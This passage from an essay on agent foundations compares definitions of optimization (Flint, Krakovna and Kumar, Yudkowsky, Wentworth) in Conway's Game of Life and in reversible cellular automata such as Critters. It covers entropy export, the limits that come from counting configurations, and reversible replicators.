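Flint's essay offers support both for and against counting like this. One definition, as worded, allows a target for only part of the universe, but Flint also insists on analysing the complete physical system, not an inert part that something else is optimizing. For a computer that searches for the lowest value of a function, for instance, the target is the set of all physical configurations of the computer in which the memory holds the right answer.

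### A formal version for Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), turn Flint's idea into definitions that a mathematician could work with:

- A pattern gives the state of every cell on the infinite grid. The machine p and its surroundings, the context c, are both patterns.
- A mask marks the cells that belong to the machine. Pasting p into c gives a configuration c(p) that matches p inside the mask and c outside it. By default, the mask covers the machine's live cells and their neighbours.
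- A property P is a set of configurations. A run achieves P if it is in P at some step. It fixes P if, from some step onwards, it is always in P.
- The machine is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P.

The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts in which the machine is robust for P. An eater is robust for "nothing left but the eater" in contexts that contain only suitable gliders heading towards it. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to a ball that settles at the bottom of a valley. At first they also counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because it becomes empty again if somebody adds a few cells that soon die. They withdrew this example because such cells also die in the empty space around any other finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify.

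Pasting merges contexts that differ only under the mask, because they give the same configuration. An outsider can do this before the run begins, but nothing inside a reversible world can do it without storing the old contents of the mask. We should therefore count the distinct configurations after pasting when we compare the size of the basin with the size of the target.

The difference between achieving and fixing a property matters much more in a reversible world than in Life. On a finite reversible grid, every configuration lies on a loop. If the target is one configuration, a run from anywhere else on its loop will eventually achieve it. A loop of a billion configurations would give a basin of a billion and a target of one, although the runs would reach the target at different times and leave it at the next step. A definition that only requires achieving the target is therefore too weak,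 because it makes every configuration on the loop an equally good target.

Requiring a run to reach the target property P and stay there is too strong. The run repeats a loop, so it can stay in P only if P contains the whole loop, including the starting configuration. The system would then have been in the target from the start and made no progress.

On an infinite grid, a run can enter P and stay there, but only if the surroundings are special. In Schaeffer's automaton, a square with nothing around it empties and stays empty, so "this square is blank" becomes permanently true. If the surroundings are random, Poincaré's theorem rules this out, because with probability 1 a run that starts outside P will be outside P again infinitely many times.

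### Repairing the definition

The sweeper needs a definition that refers to a region and a period of time. For example, we can say that a machine orders a region if, in every context in C, the region holds one of a set of target patterns at every step from s to T, and there are fewer target patterns than patterns the region might have held at the start.

Under a reversible rule, the rest of the grid must then satisfy

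final configurations of the environment ≥ starting configurations of the whole grid ÷ target patterns.

For the sweeper, the right-hand side is 1,024 ÷ 1, and the reserve can indeed end in 1,024 ways.

Flint anticipates part of this repair. Any sealed system eventually runs down, so Flint suggests that a definition could assume an external source of power or require the tendency to last only until some time T. *Defining optimization*, a page by Altair's research group Dovetail, similarly concludes that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory in systems that eventually spread out over all their states.

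A time limit does little if the target is defined over the whole grid instead of a region. If a run only has to visit a whole-grid target once during its first T steps, the basin can be at most T + 1 times as large as the target. For a million steps, this is a gain of at most 20 bits, and the runs would still not all be in the target at the same time.

One commenter on Krakovna and Kumar's post suggested treating properties as macrostates and measuring their size by their entropy. In those terms, a whole-world target must be a macrostate with at least as many members as there are starting configurations. On the grid of two 64-cell blocks, a reversible rule could send all 4,096 configurations with 63 live cells on the left and one on the right into the much larger macrostate with 48 and 16, but it couldn't send all of the larger macrostate back. A drift towards the largest macrostate wouldn't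 count as optimization for Flint either. He says that the universe doesn't qualify by approaching maximum entropy, because nearly all its possible configurations are already there.

In an automaton, blank cells serve the same purpose as Flint's power source, and their number limits how many times a system can recover from disturbances. Suppose outside interference keeps refilling a sweeper's region at random, and the sweeper can use a fresh set of ten reserve cells each time it clears the region. With 1,000 blank cells, it can clear the region 100 times, whereas the eater has no such limit.

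In a review of Flint's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will reach the target by definition. This is also true of the sweeper, but each repair uses up some of its reserve, and after a hundred repairs the next disturbance puts the system outside the basin. A useful description of a reversible optimizer should therefore include the size of its reserve.

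Flint also considers retargetability, which is how easily a tiny change can give a system a different target. Krakovna and Kumar's example is a glider gun, which can be rotated to send gliders into any quarter of the board. This definition works unchanged in a reversible world because it compares different machines and doesn't require their histories to merge. The sweeper is highly retargetable. Whatever pattern the designer puts in the reserve will appear in the region, so changing at most ten cells selects any of 1,024 targets.

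The same feature makes the sweeper fragile, because if a stray pattern flips one cell of the reserve, a cell in the region gets the wrong value. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability are generally in tension in this way, since a context can contain something that retargets the machine.

### Yudkowsky's optimization power

Flint's targets divide outcomes into hits and misses. Kosoy thinks that a utility function, which allows degrees of success, is more natural for agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already proposed a graded measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering and a way to measure sets of outcomes, such as counting them. The optimization power of an outcome is

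log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good).

If we prefer fewer gliders, the eater's empty path is the best of 1,024 outcomes and scores 10 bits. If we prefer fewer live cells in the region, the sweeper's result also scores 10 bits. The measure applies to one outcome at a time, so it doesn't matter whether other starting configurations would have merged with this one.

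Yudkowsky discusses how optimization moves disorder elsewhere, using the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows how the switch is set. Forcing it into the right position means getting rid of one bit of entropy, for instance by sending a photon of waste heat into space. Nobody cares about the photon, so the world has improved by the standards of the person at the switch. Yudkowsky writes that the second law would make optimization impossible if people cared equally about every detail of the universe.

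Suppose we want the sweeper to leave as few live cells as possible in the region and the reserve together, and the region starts with five. Of the 1,048,576 patterns of the twenty cells, 21,700 have at most five live cells, so the optimization power is about 5.6 bits. The swap moves the five live cells to the reserve, and the optimization power is still about 5.6 bits.

Optimization power doesn't require states to merge, but reversibility limits how often it can be high. If we rank all the configurations of a finite grid and take the best 2⁻ᵏ of them as the target, then by the earlier counting argument, a run from a uniformly random start has a chance of exactly 2⁻ᵏ of being in the target at any given step. The chance of scoring at least 10 bits is therefore 1 in 1,024, whichever reversible rule the world follows and whatever machines form in it.

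The average optimization power can't change either. If a large number of configurations are ranked without ties, their average is about 1.44 bits, and it is still 1.44 after a million reversible steps. In Life the average can rise or fall, depending on which configurations merge.

So if some starting configurations do better than chance, others must do worse. The sweeper's twenty cells have 1,048,576 possible starting patterns. The region ends blank in exactly 1,024 of them, those in which the reserve starts blank. In another 1,023, the region starts blank and the sweeper fills it with junk.

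A designer gets around this by choosing the initial state. A blank reserve has a one-in-1,024 chance of occurring at random, so the ten bits of optimization power in the result come from the designer's ten bits of preparation. Janzing's free energy has the same form as Yudkowsky's measure, but it uses a set of acceptable configurations in place of the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

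Yudkowsky argues that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimization process. A commenter replied that we also need to know how likely the outcome would be if there were an optimizer. If any optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer. The problem is worse in a reversible world, where 10-bit outcomes from uniformly random starts are exactly as common whether or not the rule allows intelligent machines, so we can't infer from their frequency whether such machines exist.

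Someone could also choose the ordering after seeing the result. Altair admits in a *draft introduction to optimization* that we could take whatever a system did and declare that it was optimizing for that. If the sweeper's region ended as 0110100111, an ordering with that pattern at the top would give it 10 bits. Yudkowsky answers that assuming a preference must make the overall description of events shorter. Naming an arbitrary ten-cell pattern takes about ten bits, which cancels the gain. The preference "as few live cells as possible" also applies to regions of a million cells, where the bits needed to describe it are negligible compared with the score.

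Altair has since developed related measures. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* describes his absolute optimization as the number of bits needed to specify how far up the ordering a state is. Another of his drafts, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, uses relative optimization to compare a system at different times and counterfactual optimization for systems that would move up or down the ordering by default.

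In a reversible world, the counterfactual definition depends on what replaces the machine. Suppose a machine in Schaeffer's automaton clears a square. If we replace the machine with empty cells, the square may clear anyway, in which case the machine gets no credit. If we replace it with random cells, the square will probably stay disordered, and the machine gets full credit. Empty cells aren't a neutral baseline because they are a resource.

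### Optimization as shorter descriptions

John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, proposed a definition based on message length. It starts with a probability distribution q that describes how we'd like the world to look. An efficient code for q gives short codewords to likely states and long ones to unlikely states, so that state x takes log₂(1/q(x)) bits. Optimizing means changing the world so that its state takes fewer bits on average in this fixed code.

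This is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. If u(x) is the utility of state x and a is any positive number, let

q(x) = 2^(a·u(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of the name for x is then log₂ Z − a·u(x), so a shorter average name means a higher average utility. In the other direction, any q gives a utility function, log₂ q(x). (With infinitely many states, Z may be infinite, and then only differences in length make sense.) Because a is arbitrary, the number of bits saved has no meaning until somebody fixes the code.

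Let p be the actual distribution of states. To split the average length into two parts, write log₂(1/q(x)) as log₂(1/p(x)) + log₂(p(x)/q(x)) and average over p:

average length = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the Shannon entropy. D(p‖q), the relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(p(x)/q(x)) under p. It measures how badly the model q fits the actual distribution p. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

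For the sweeper, suppose that under q the region's ten cells are independent and each is live with probability 0.01. Before the swap, describing the region takes 33.3 bits on average, of which 10 are entropy and 23.3 are due to q's poor fit. Afterwards it takes about 0.1 bits, all due to poor fit. The numbers are the same for the eater if, under q, each of the ten places contains a glider with probability 0.01.

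The accounts look different if we include the reserve. We don't care what it holds, so let q make all its patterns equally likely, which adds 10 bits to every description:

| | Entropy | Poor fit | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region and reserve before the swap | 10 bits | 33.3 bits | 43.3 bits |
| Region and reserve after the swap | 10 bits | 0.1 bits | 10.1 bits |

The entropy of the twenty cells hasn't changed, so all of the improvement comes from a better fit to the model. Wentworth notes that this happens whenever the entropy is fixed, and that optimizing then amounts to making the world look like the model. He also shows how to turn any problem into one of this kind by adding variables whose values are all equally likely under the model. A reversible world already contains such variables in the cells that nobody cares about. Ten of the 33.3 bits of poor fit at the start come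 from the reserve, which is blank although every pattern there is equally likely under the model. Those ten bits represent the order that the sweeper will use up.

### Optimization that raises entropy

The split also shows that a region's entropy can rise while someone optimizes it. For example, someone who stirs milk into coffee wants the two mixed, and the mixed state can be realized in many more ways than the unmixed one.

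Suppose that a ten-cell region starts blank, and somebody wants exactly five live cells in it. There are 252 patterns of this kind. Let q share a probability of 0.99 equally among them and 0.01 among the other 772. A machine replaces the blank region with one of the 252 at random:

| | Entropy | Poor fit | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank region | 0 bits | 16.2 bits | 16.2 bits |
| Random pattern with five live cells | 7.98 bits | 0.01 bits | 7.99 bits |

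The average length falls by more than 8 bits, although the entropy rises by nearly 8 bits. Under a reversible rule, either the new entropy must come from the environment or the region must become correlated with the environment. A sweeper with a random reserve and a blank region would supply the entropy while clearing its own reserve.

Yudkowsky's measure also gives the mixed region a positive score, log₂(1,024/252), or about 2 bits. Flint's definition gives an answer only when we specify which patterns the region could have started with. If it could have started with any of the 1,024 patterns, the machine has narrowed them to 252 and counts as an optimizer. The machine doesn't count as one if the region was certain to start blank, because then there was only one possible starting pattern.

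None of this rewards entropy for its own sake. A machine that always produced the same pattern with five live cells would score equally well on Wentworth's measure, because all 252 patterns have names of the same length. A utility function on individual states cannot express the need for an unpredictable result, such as a lottery draw or a password, because unpredictability is a property of the distribution.

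So "a decrease in entropy" is wrong as a general definition of optimization, even for a region. Optimizing a region lowers its entropy when the desired states are few compared with the states the region might otherwise be in.

### Should a definition charge for exported disorder?

The same machines can score well or badly depending on which cells we include:

| | Eater, whole grid | Sweeper, region only | Sweeper, region and reserve |
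|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states, in bits (Flint) | 10 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 |
| Optimization power of the result (Yudkowsky) | 10 bits | 10 bits | same as before |
| Fall in average length (Wentworth) | 33.1 bits | 33.1 bits | 0 bits |

Under the preferences in the last column, a live cell in the reserve is as undesirable as a live cell in the region.

A refrigerator raises the same question. Suppose it takes 1,000 joules of heat from food at 2 degrees Celsius, uses 300 joules of electricity, and releases 1,300 joules into a kitchen at 22 degrees. The inside loses about 3.64 joules per kelvin of entropy and the air outside gains about 4.41. The entropy inside the refrigerator therefore falls by some 3.8 × 10²³ bits, while the total for the room, including the refrigerator, rises by about 8 × 10²² bits.

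One reason to count exported entropy against an optimizer is that a measure that ignores it can grow without limit while nothing changes overall. For example, two sweepers could share the same twenty cells, one designed to blank the left ten and the other to blank the right ten, and take turns swapping the contents of the two halves. Each swap removes 10 bits of entropy from the half that the sweeper making the swap is designed to blank. After 100 swaps, the two sweepers have removed 1,000 bits between them by this measure, but the twenty cells are exactly as they were at the start.

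But a full charge would abolish nearly all optimization. Subtract the environment's gain in entropy from the region's loss, and the equation for a reversible grid gives

fall in H(R) − rise in H(E) = fall in I(R;E).

If the region and its environment start out independent, the right-hand side can't be positive. The sweeper would score zero and the refrigerator below zero. A machine could earn a positive score only by using up information it already shared with the region, which is the third of Daniel C's routes. Even Maxwell's demon would gain nothing overall, because it would lose one bit when it copied the region and regain that bit when it cleared the region. The eater would still score its full 10 bits. Under a definition of this kind, there would be plenty of optimization in Life and hardly any in a world like ours.

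A separate measure of efficiency is a better place to count the resources an optimizer uses. Yudkowsky has suggested elsewhere measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. A wasteful refrigerator would then still count as an optimizer, but an inefficient one.

We would have to decide whether to count the entropy added to the environment or the blank cells used. In the earlier example of ten live cells somewhere among 1,000, a machine that can't examine the region to find the live cells needs 1,000 blank cells to remove 78 bits of entropy. It wastes nothing by the first measure, because the environment's entropy rises by only 78 bits, but it is less than 8 percent efficient by the second.

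Daniel C describes how to read the remaining room directly from a machine's memory. The memory holds data, then a 1 to mark the end, then only zeros, which are free memory. The entropy of the macrostate equals the length of the data. Compressing the data recovers some zeros, but waste that goes into the environment is harder to reduce, since the machine must compress it before it mixes with everything else. So the entropy counted for the same disorder can depend on when the machine processes it.

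### Who decides where the region ends?

If a definition doesn't count the entropy a region exports against the reduction inside it, the result depends on where the region's boundary is drawn. In a reversible world, any definition based on falling entropy has this dependence, because the entropy of the whole never falls. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem about controllers also concerns a chosen part of the world. Yudkowsky doesn't regard the choice as a defect, since preferences already separate the things people care about from everything else. For example, the owner of a refrigerator cares about the milk but not about the exact motion of the air behind the machine.

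Flint argues that many systems, such as a growing tree, can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. Asking whether a person's liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This objection doesn't apply to a definition for a reversible world, which only has to separate the features that belong to the target, such as a full-grown trunk and branches, from the details of soil and air that can absorb the disorder.

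The objection to relying on a boundary is that a suitable one is too easy to find. If a coin toss decides whether a square contains a glider, and any glider then flies out, the square has lost 1 bit of entropy. In Schaeffer's automaton, every finite pattern with empty surroundings eventually leaves where it started. We could find optimization almost anywhere by drawing boundaries after the run, just as we could by choosing the preferences afterwards.

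Order can also belong to a group of cells without being present in any smaller part of it. In *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Altair considers a box of balls in which one bit records whether the number of balls is even. Adding or removing any ball changes the bit, so it isn't stored in any particular ball. Similarly, suppose that ten cells on a grid are random except that the number of live ones is always even. Any nine of them have the full 9 bits of entropy, but all ten together also have only 9. A machine that put ten fully random cells into this state would remove one bit of entropy, but an observer who saw only some of them couldn't detect the change.

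Fixing the boundary before the run deals with the first objection, especially if the region has a short description. Flint's emphasis on disturbances also helps, because varying the surroundings tests whether a region becomes orderly only because its contents happened to leave. If something blocks a glider's way, the square it would have left no longer empties itself, whereas a robot moving a ball to the bottom of a valley can lift it over a barrier. The second objection is a reason to let the "region" be any set of features, including a total or a parity, not only a patch of cells.

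The choice still depends on somebody's interests. In the sweeper's reversible world, one run clears ten cells and fills ten others in the reserve. Someone who wanted the reserve blank would see that run as damage.

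## Is a reversible automaton a better testbed than the Game of Life?

The eater and the sweeper each turn 1,024 possible starts into a clean region, but only the eater is an optimizer under some definitions. The choice of automaton can therefore affect what researchers conclude about optimizers, and most have chosen Life. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* lists the work of Flint and of Krakovna and Kumar, Christiano's 2022 post about finding gliders, and SafeLife, a set of safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning that Wainwright and Eckersley published in 2019.

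### The case for reversible rules

Altair likes Life because it is deterministic and discrete, limits how fast signals can travel, can run any computation, and makes every agent part of the world it acts on. Critters and the billiard ball automaton have all these properties too. Altair expects conclusions about optimization and agency to be more accurate if they come from a world whose laws are reversible, as ours appear to be.

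Christiano's comment on Flint's essay shows how a result in Life could mislead. If somebody found a small machine that draws a smiley face on almost any random Life grid, they might naturally conclude that a small agent can take control of a vast world it knows nothing about. In a reversible world, the counting limit rules out such control if the surroundings are random.

Reversible rules also make it easier to find a starting grid that leads to a desired result. *Reversible Cellular Automata* (2013) describes a simulator with a "Reverse Play" button, which lets a researcher run the result backwards to find that grid. In Life, the researcher would have to search for a predecessor at every step, and there may not be one. But running backwards fixes every cell of the starting grid, so it doesn't produce a machine that can cope with unknown surroundings.

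### The case for Life

In the discussion under Flint's essay, one participant suggested Critters and another asked why people talk so much more about Life. Oscar Cunningham offered two possible reasons. Life's rule is simpler, which makes it a better example of complexity arising from simple laws, and self-replication should be harder in Critters because a replicator there would need food.

Life also has many known patterns, including guns, eaters and well-studied collisions. The experiments on clearing ash would have been much harder without them. Life's advantage in software is smaller, since Golly includes Critters and lets users define their own rules.

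Cunningham's point about food follows from the conserved number of live cells. If a machine in Critters has 1,000 live cells, it must collect another 1,000 for every copy. In Life, births supply the new cells, so the machine doesn't have to collect them. Whether this makes Life a better testbed depends on the question, since real organisms need food.

### Replicators in reversible automata

The need for food comes from conserving live cells, which a reversible rule doesn't have to do. In 1996, Morita and Imai built replicators in a reversible two-dimensional automaton called SR8. *3次元可逆自己増殖セルオートマトンについて* (Hori, Imai and Morita, 1999) explains how SR8 works and extends it to three dimensions.

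SR8 divides each cell into five parts, one for the cell itself and one for each of its four neighbours. Each part has eight possible states. At every step, the cells exchange these parts, and a table then replaces the five parts now in each cell with five new ones. The table is one-to-one, so the automaton is reversible.

The simplest replicator is a "Worm", a wire that carries signals from its tail to its head. Pairs of signals are commands that make the head grow straight ahead, left or right. The tail's shape becomes a new command, and the tail then shrinks by one cell. The command records which way the tail was bent, so removing the cell erases no information. Other commands make the Worm branch, and it can then reproduce indefinitely as long as it doesn't run into itself.

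A "Loop" is a closed wire that grows an arm, sends a description of its shape along it, and splits off the arm as a daughter. In a modified version of SR8, each daughter is rotated 90 degrees, and the Loops collide after four generations. Hori and colleagues avoid the collision by adding direction commands that change where the daughters appear. In the three-dimensional automaton, SR9, they use such commands to make one Loop produce a chain of linked Loops.

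Neither kind of replicator leaves garbage behind, but both need blank cells because each copy fills empty space. Maxwell's demon does the same on a smaller scale when it copies a bit into blank memory. The demonstrations take place in otherwise empty space, so they don't show how a replicator would cope with unknown debris.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with a goal-directed agent in a reversible automaton. One comment under Altair's post cites a study that trained robust moving "agents" in Lenia, a continuous relative of Life. Lenia's continuous states let a computer improve a pattern through many small adjustments. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, object that Lenia's creatures are only about as large as the range of its interactions, which makes them more like fundamental particles than machines built from parts.

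### Is reversibility enough?

A testbed might also need other features of physics. In a comment on Altair's post, tailcalled argued for relativity. In its everyday form, relativity means that adding the same velocity to everything in a possible history gives another possible history, so a machine that works on the ground also works on a smoothly moving train. Altair had replied that relativity matters less than reversibility at everyday speeds, but this form matters at any speed.

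tailcalled suspected that no interesting automaton has this property if adding a velocity simply shifts the cells. A short proof confirms it:

1. Take any configuration and add a velocity of one cell per step to the right. Nothing has moved yet at time 0, so the configuration is the same as before.
2. One step later, everything must be one cell further right than it would have been.
3. A configuration has only one successor, so shifting the successor by one cell must leave it unchanged. Every row must therefore be uniform.
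4. Cells far apart in a row can't affect each other within one step. They can agree in every case only if the rule gives them the same state whatever their neighbours are.

The only such rules turn every grid into the same uniform grid, so none of them is reversible. tailcalled suggested storing a velocity in each cell, but thought this would mean giving up the automaton's speed limit. Special relativity has a speed limit, but tailcalled thought it can't work on a grid.

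Others defended the idea of motion in automata. One pointed out that physicists assign velocities to quasiparticles, which are disturbances that move through a material like particles, even in systems without this symmetry. Another wrote that particles in quantum field theory are also travelling patterns, much like gliders.

So velocity is meaningful in an automaton, but a designer can't choose it freely. The four-cell glider in Critters always takes four steps to move two cells, and a stationary machine needs a new design before it can move. Conclusions about pushing, catching or throwing things may therefore not carry over to physics, but the limits that come from counting configurations do, because they depend only on reversibility. Life doesn't have relativity either, so the lack of it in Critters is no reason to prefer Life.

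### Life as a world with a sink for disorder

A stronger defence of Life is that everyday processes rarely look reversible. A ball rolls to a stop whether it started fast or slow. The difference survives as a little extra heat in the floor and the air, which nobody tracks. A model that includes only the ball will merge the two histories, just as Life merges a block and a pre-block. Life could therefore represent an ordinary reversible world in which disorder drains into an unlimited sink that the model leaves out.

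According to Toffoli and Margolus, early researchers built irreversibility into their automata because they were modelling processes such as chemical reactions and biological organization, and wanted to explore the consequences of irreversible behaviour rather than its origins. Computers were also slow, so leaving out the surroundings was practical. But Toffoli and Margolus warn that such models give the illusion of a "fairy world" without the second law, where a computer can run forever without any supply.

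### Life inside a reversible automaton

Toffoli proved that a reversible automaton can simulate any automaton with one dimension fewer, and his proof shows what this sink would have to be like. *Morita construction* (2026), a talk in memory of Kenichi Morita, gives a simple version for one-dimensional automata. The same formulas work for Life if we stack infinitely many Life grids.

Each plane i has two layers, a present xᵢ and a record yᵢ. At every step,

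new xᵢ = F(xᵢ) ⊕ yᵢ

new yᵢ = xᵢ₊₁,

where F is Life's rule and ⊕ is the same flipping operation as before. To undo a step, we read the old xᵢ from the record in plane i − 1, and then recover the old yᵢ as F(old xᵢ) ⊕ new xᵢ.

Suppose that plane 0 starts with a pre-block and everything else is blank:

| Step | Plane 0, present | Plane −1, present | Plane −1, record | Plane −2, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
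| 0 | pre-block | blank | blank | blank |
| 1 | block | blank | pre-block | blank |
| 2 | block | pre-block | block | blank |
| 3 | block | blank | block | pre-block |

Plane 0 alone looks like ordinary Life. The pre-block has become a block, and plane 0 holds no trace of the missing corner. That trace is in the other planes and keeps moving away. If plane 0 had started with a block, it would look the same after step 1, but the pattern moving away would be a block instead of a pre-block.

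Plane 0 depends on blank cells in the higher-numbered planes. At every step it must receive a blank record from plane 1; any other record flips cells, and Life's rule fails. Junk in plane −1 or beyond never affects plane 0, because information in the stack travels only towards lower-numbered planes.

With infinitely many blank planes, this never happens. If there are only 1,000 planes, joined in a ring, plane 0 follows Life exactly for 1,999 steps. By then the starting pattern has travelled around the ring, and at step 2,000 it flips cells in plane 0. In general, a ring of L planes gives 2L − 1 correct steps. If L is 1, the formulas become Fredkin's second-order version of Life, in which the starting pattern flips cells at step 2.

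An eater in plane 0 can keep absorbing gliders only while blank records keep arriving. The stack uses up blank records at every step, even when Life erases nothing. It uses far more than entropy requires, since a random Life grid can lose at most 1 bit per cell in total and, by counting alone, a single blank layer could hold all the lost information.

If a corner machine can draw Flint's smiley face in Life, it can also draw it in this reversible world. To run for 10⁶⁰ steps, it would need a ring of about 5 × 10⁵⁹ planes, all but one blank. This doesn't break the counting limit, because the designer now knows the starting state of nearly every cell.

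Cotler and colleagues use Toffoli's result to prove that reversible automata with two or more dimensions can support universal self-replicators, which can run any computation and build any pattern, including themselves, from a description. They first redesign von Neumann's two-dimensional replicator to work on a single row, then embed that row in a reversible automaton.

The stack also shows that Life's sink reaches every cell, removes information immediately, and never sends anything back. Real surroundings do send back disturbances, such as the random jostling of warm air. Toffoli and Margolus also point out that a complete design in a reversible automaton needs extra circuitry to balance its entropy, much as ordinary computers need a power supply and cooling. A machine in Life has no such parts, so its design may leave out much of what a real machine would need.

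### Without an extra dimension

A two-dimensional grid has no neighbouring plane to take the discarded information. Cotler and colleagues cite Hertling's proof that a reversible automaton can't simulate an irreversible one of the same dimension if a fixed local code must translate between the grids and every simulated step must take the same time. Intuitively, every part of an infinite grid may be discarding information at once, so no part has room for what its neighbours discard.

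Simulation does work in the opposite direction, since Durand and Róka showed that Life can simulate any two-dimensional automaton, including Critters. Inhabitants of a Critters world built inside Life would find their laws reversible, although the Life cells underneath would keep erasing information. The Wolfram Physics Project's *A Class of Models with the Potential to Represent Fundamental Physics* similarly suggests that our universe's underlying rule could be irreversible and still lead to effectively reversible behaviour. But the inhabitants of the Critters world would face the limits of a reversible world in anything they built from Critters cells.

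Relaxing Hertling's conditions makes simulation possible. Morita showed that a one-dimensional reversible automaton can simulate any one-dimensional automaton if only finitely many cells are non-blank. Each simulated step takes time proportional to the number of non-blank cells, so simulated replicators slow down as they multiply. Cotler and colleagues don't accept this as replication, because the copies don't keep the same behaviour over time. They conjecture that a one-dimensional reversible automaton with universal replicators exists, but nobody has built one.

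*Simulation and Intrinsic Universality among Reversible Cellular Automata* (Durand-Lose, 2018) handles infinite patterns by letting different cells reach the same simulated moment at different times. A timetable lists when to read each cell, and a decoder translates the result. Both are the same for every starting pattern, so little of the computation can be hidden in them.

In one dimension, the simulation works like this:

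1. A signal moves back and forth across a zone that keeps growing, and updates simulated cells as it passes.
2. Each update uses up the old states of a cell and its two neighbours. The automaton packs these three states into a record.
3. It puts the record in an empty slot on a conveyor belt, a separate layer that carries it out of the zone.
4. On its nth round trip, the signal makes n updates on the way out and n on the way back. Cells nearer the middle of the zone are further ahead in simulated time.

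After 100 round trips, the automaton has put 10,100 records on the belt. These records never interact again, but each new one needs an empty slot, so the belt plays the same role as Toffoli's blank planes. An infinite grid can supply empty slots forever, but on a ring the old records would eventually come back.

The drawback is that the automaton needs infinite time to simulate even one step of the whole grid, although it finishes any finite part in finite time. Durand-Lose calls the simulation "peculiar" and still lists the ordinary version of the problem as open, while Cotler and colleagues think Hertling's proof settles it for their stricter definition.

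### Choosing an automaton

Life is a good choice for studying questions that don't involve how disorder is disposed of, such as how a pattern repairs itself, how to recognize an agent in a running grid, or how a machine might deal with debris. It also suits the study of how organized things arise from random beginnings. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that on any large enough Life grid, some fraction of random starts will lead to self-replication. Under a reversible rule, a uniformly random grid stays uniformly random, so an experiment on the origin of replicators would have to start from a more orderly grid.

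A reversible automaton is the better choice for questions about how much blank memory an optimizer uses, what it must know about its surroundings, and how long it can keep going. For example, a computer can turn an input into an output while producing as little entropy as we like, but an agent has to keep observing, acting and talking to others indefinitely. Hanson (1992) asks in *Reversible Agents* whether this makes some additional entropy unavoidable. The Game of Life can't help answer that, because its rule erases information without producing entropy elsewhere.

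The choice of reversible rule also matters. Material is scarce in Critters, and finite patterns scatter in Schaeffer's automaton, so a result that holds in only one of them may depend on those features rather than on reversibility.
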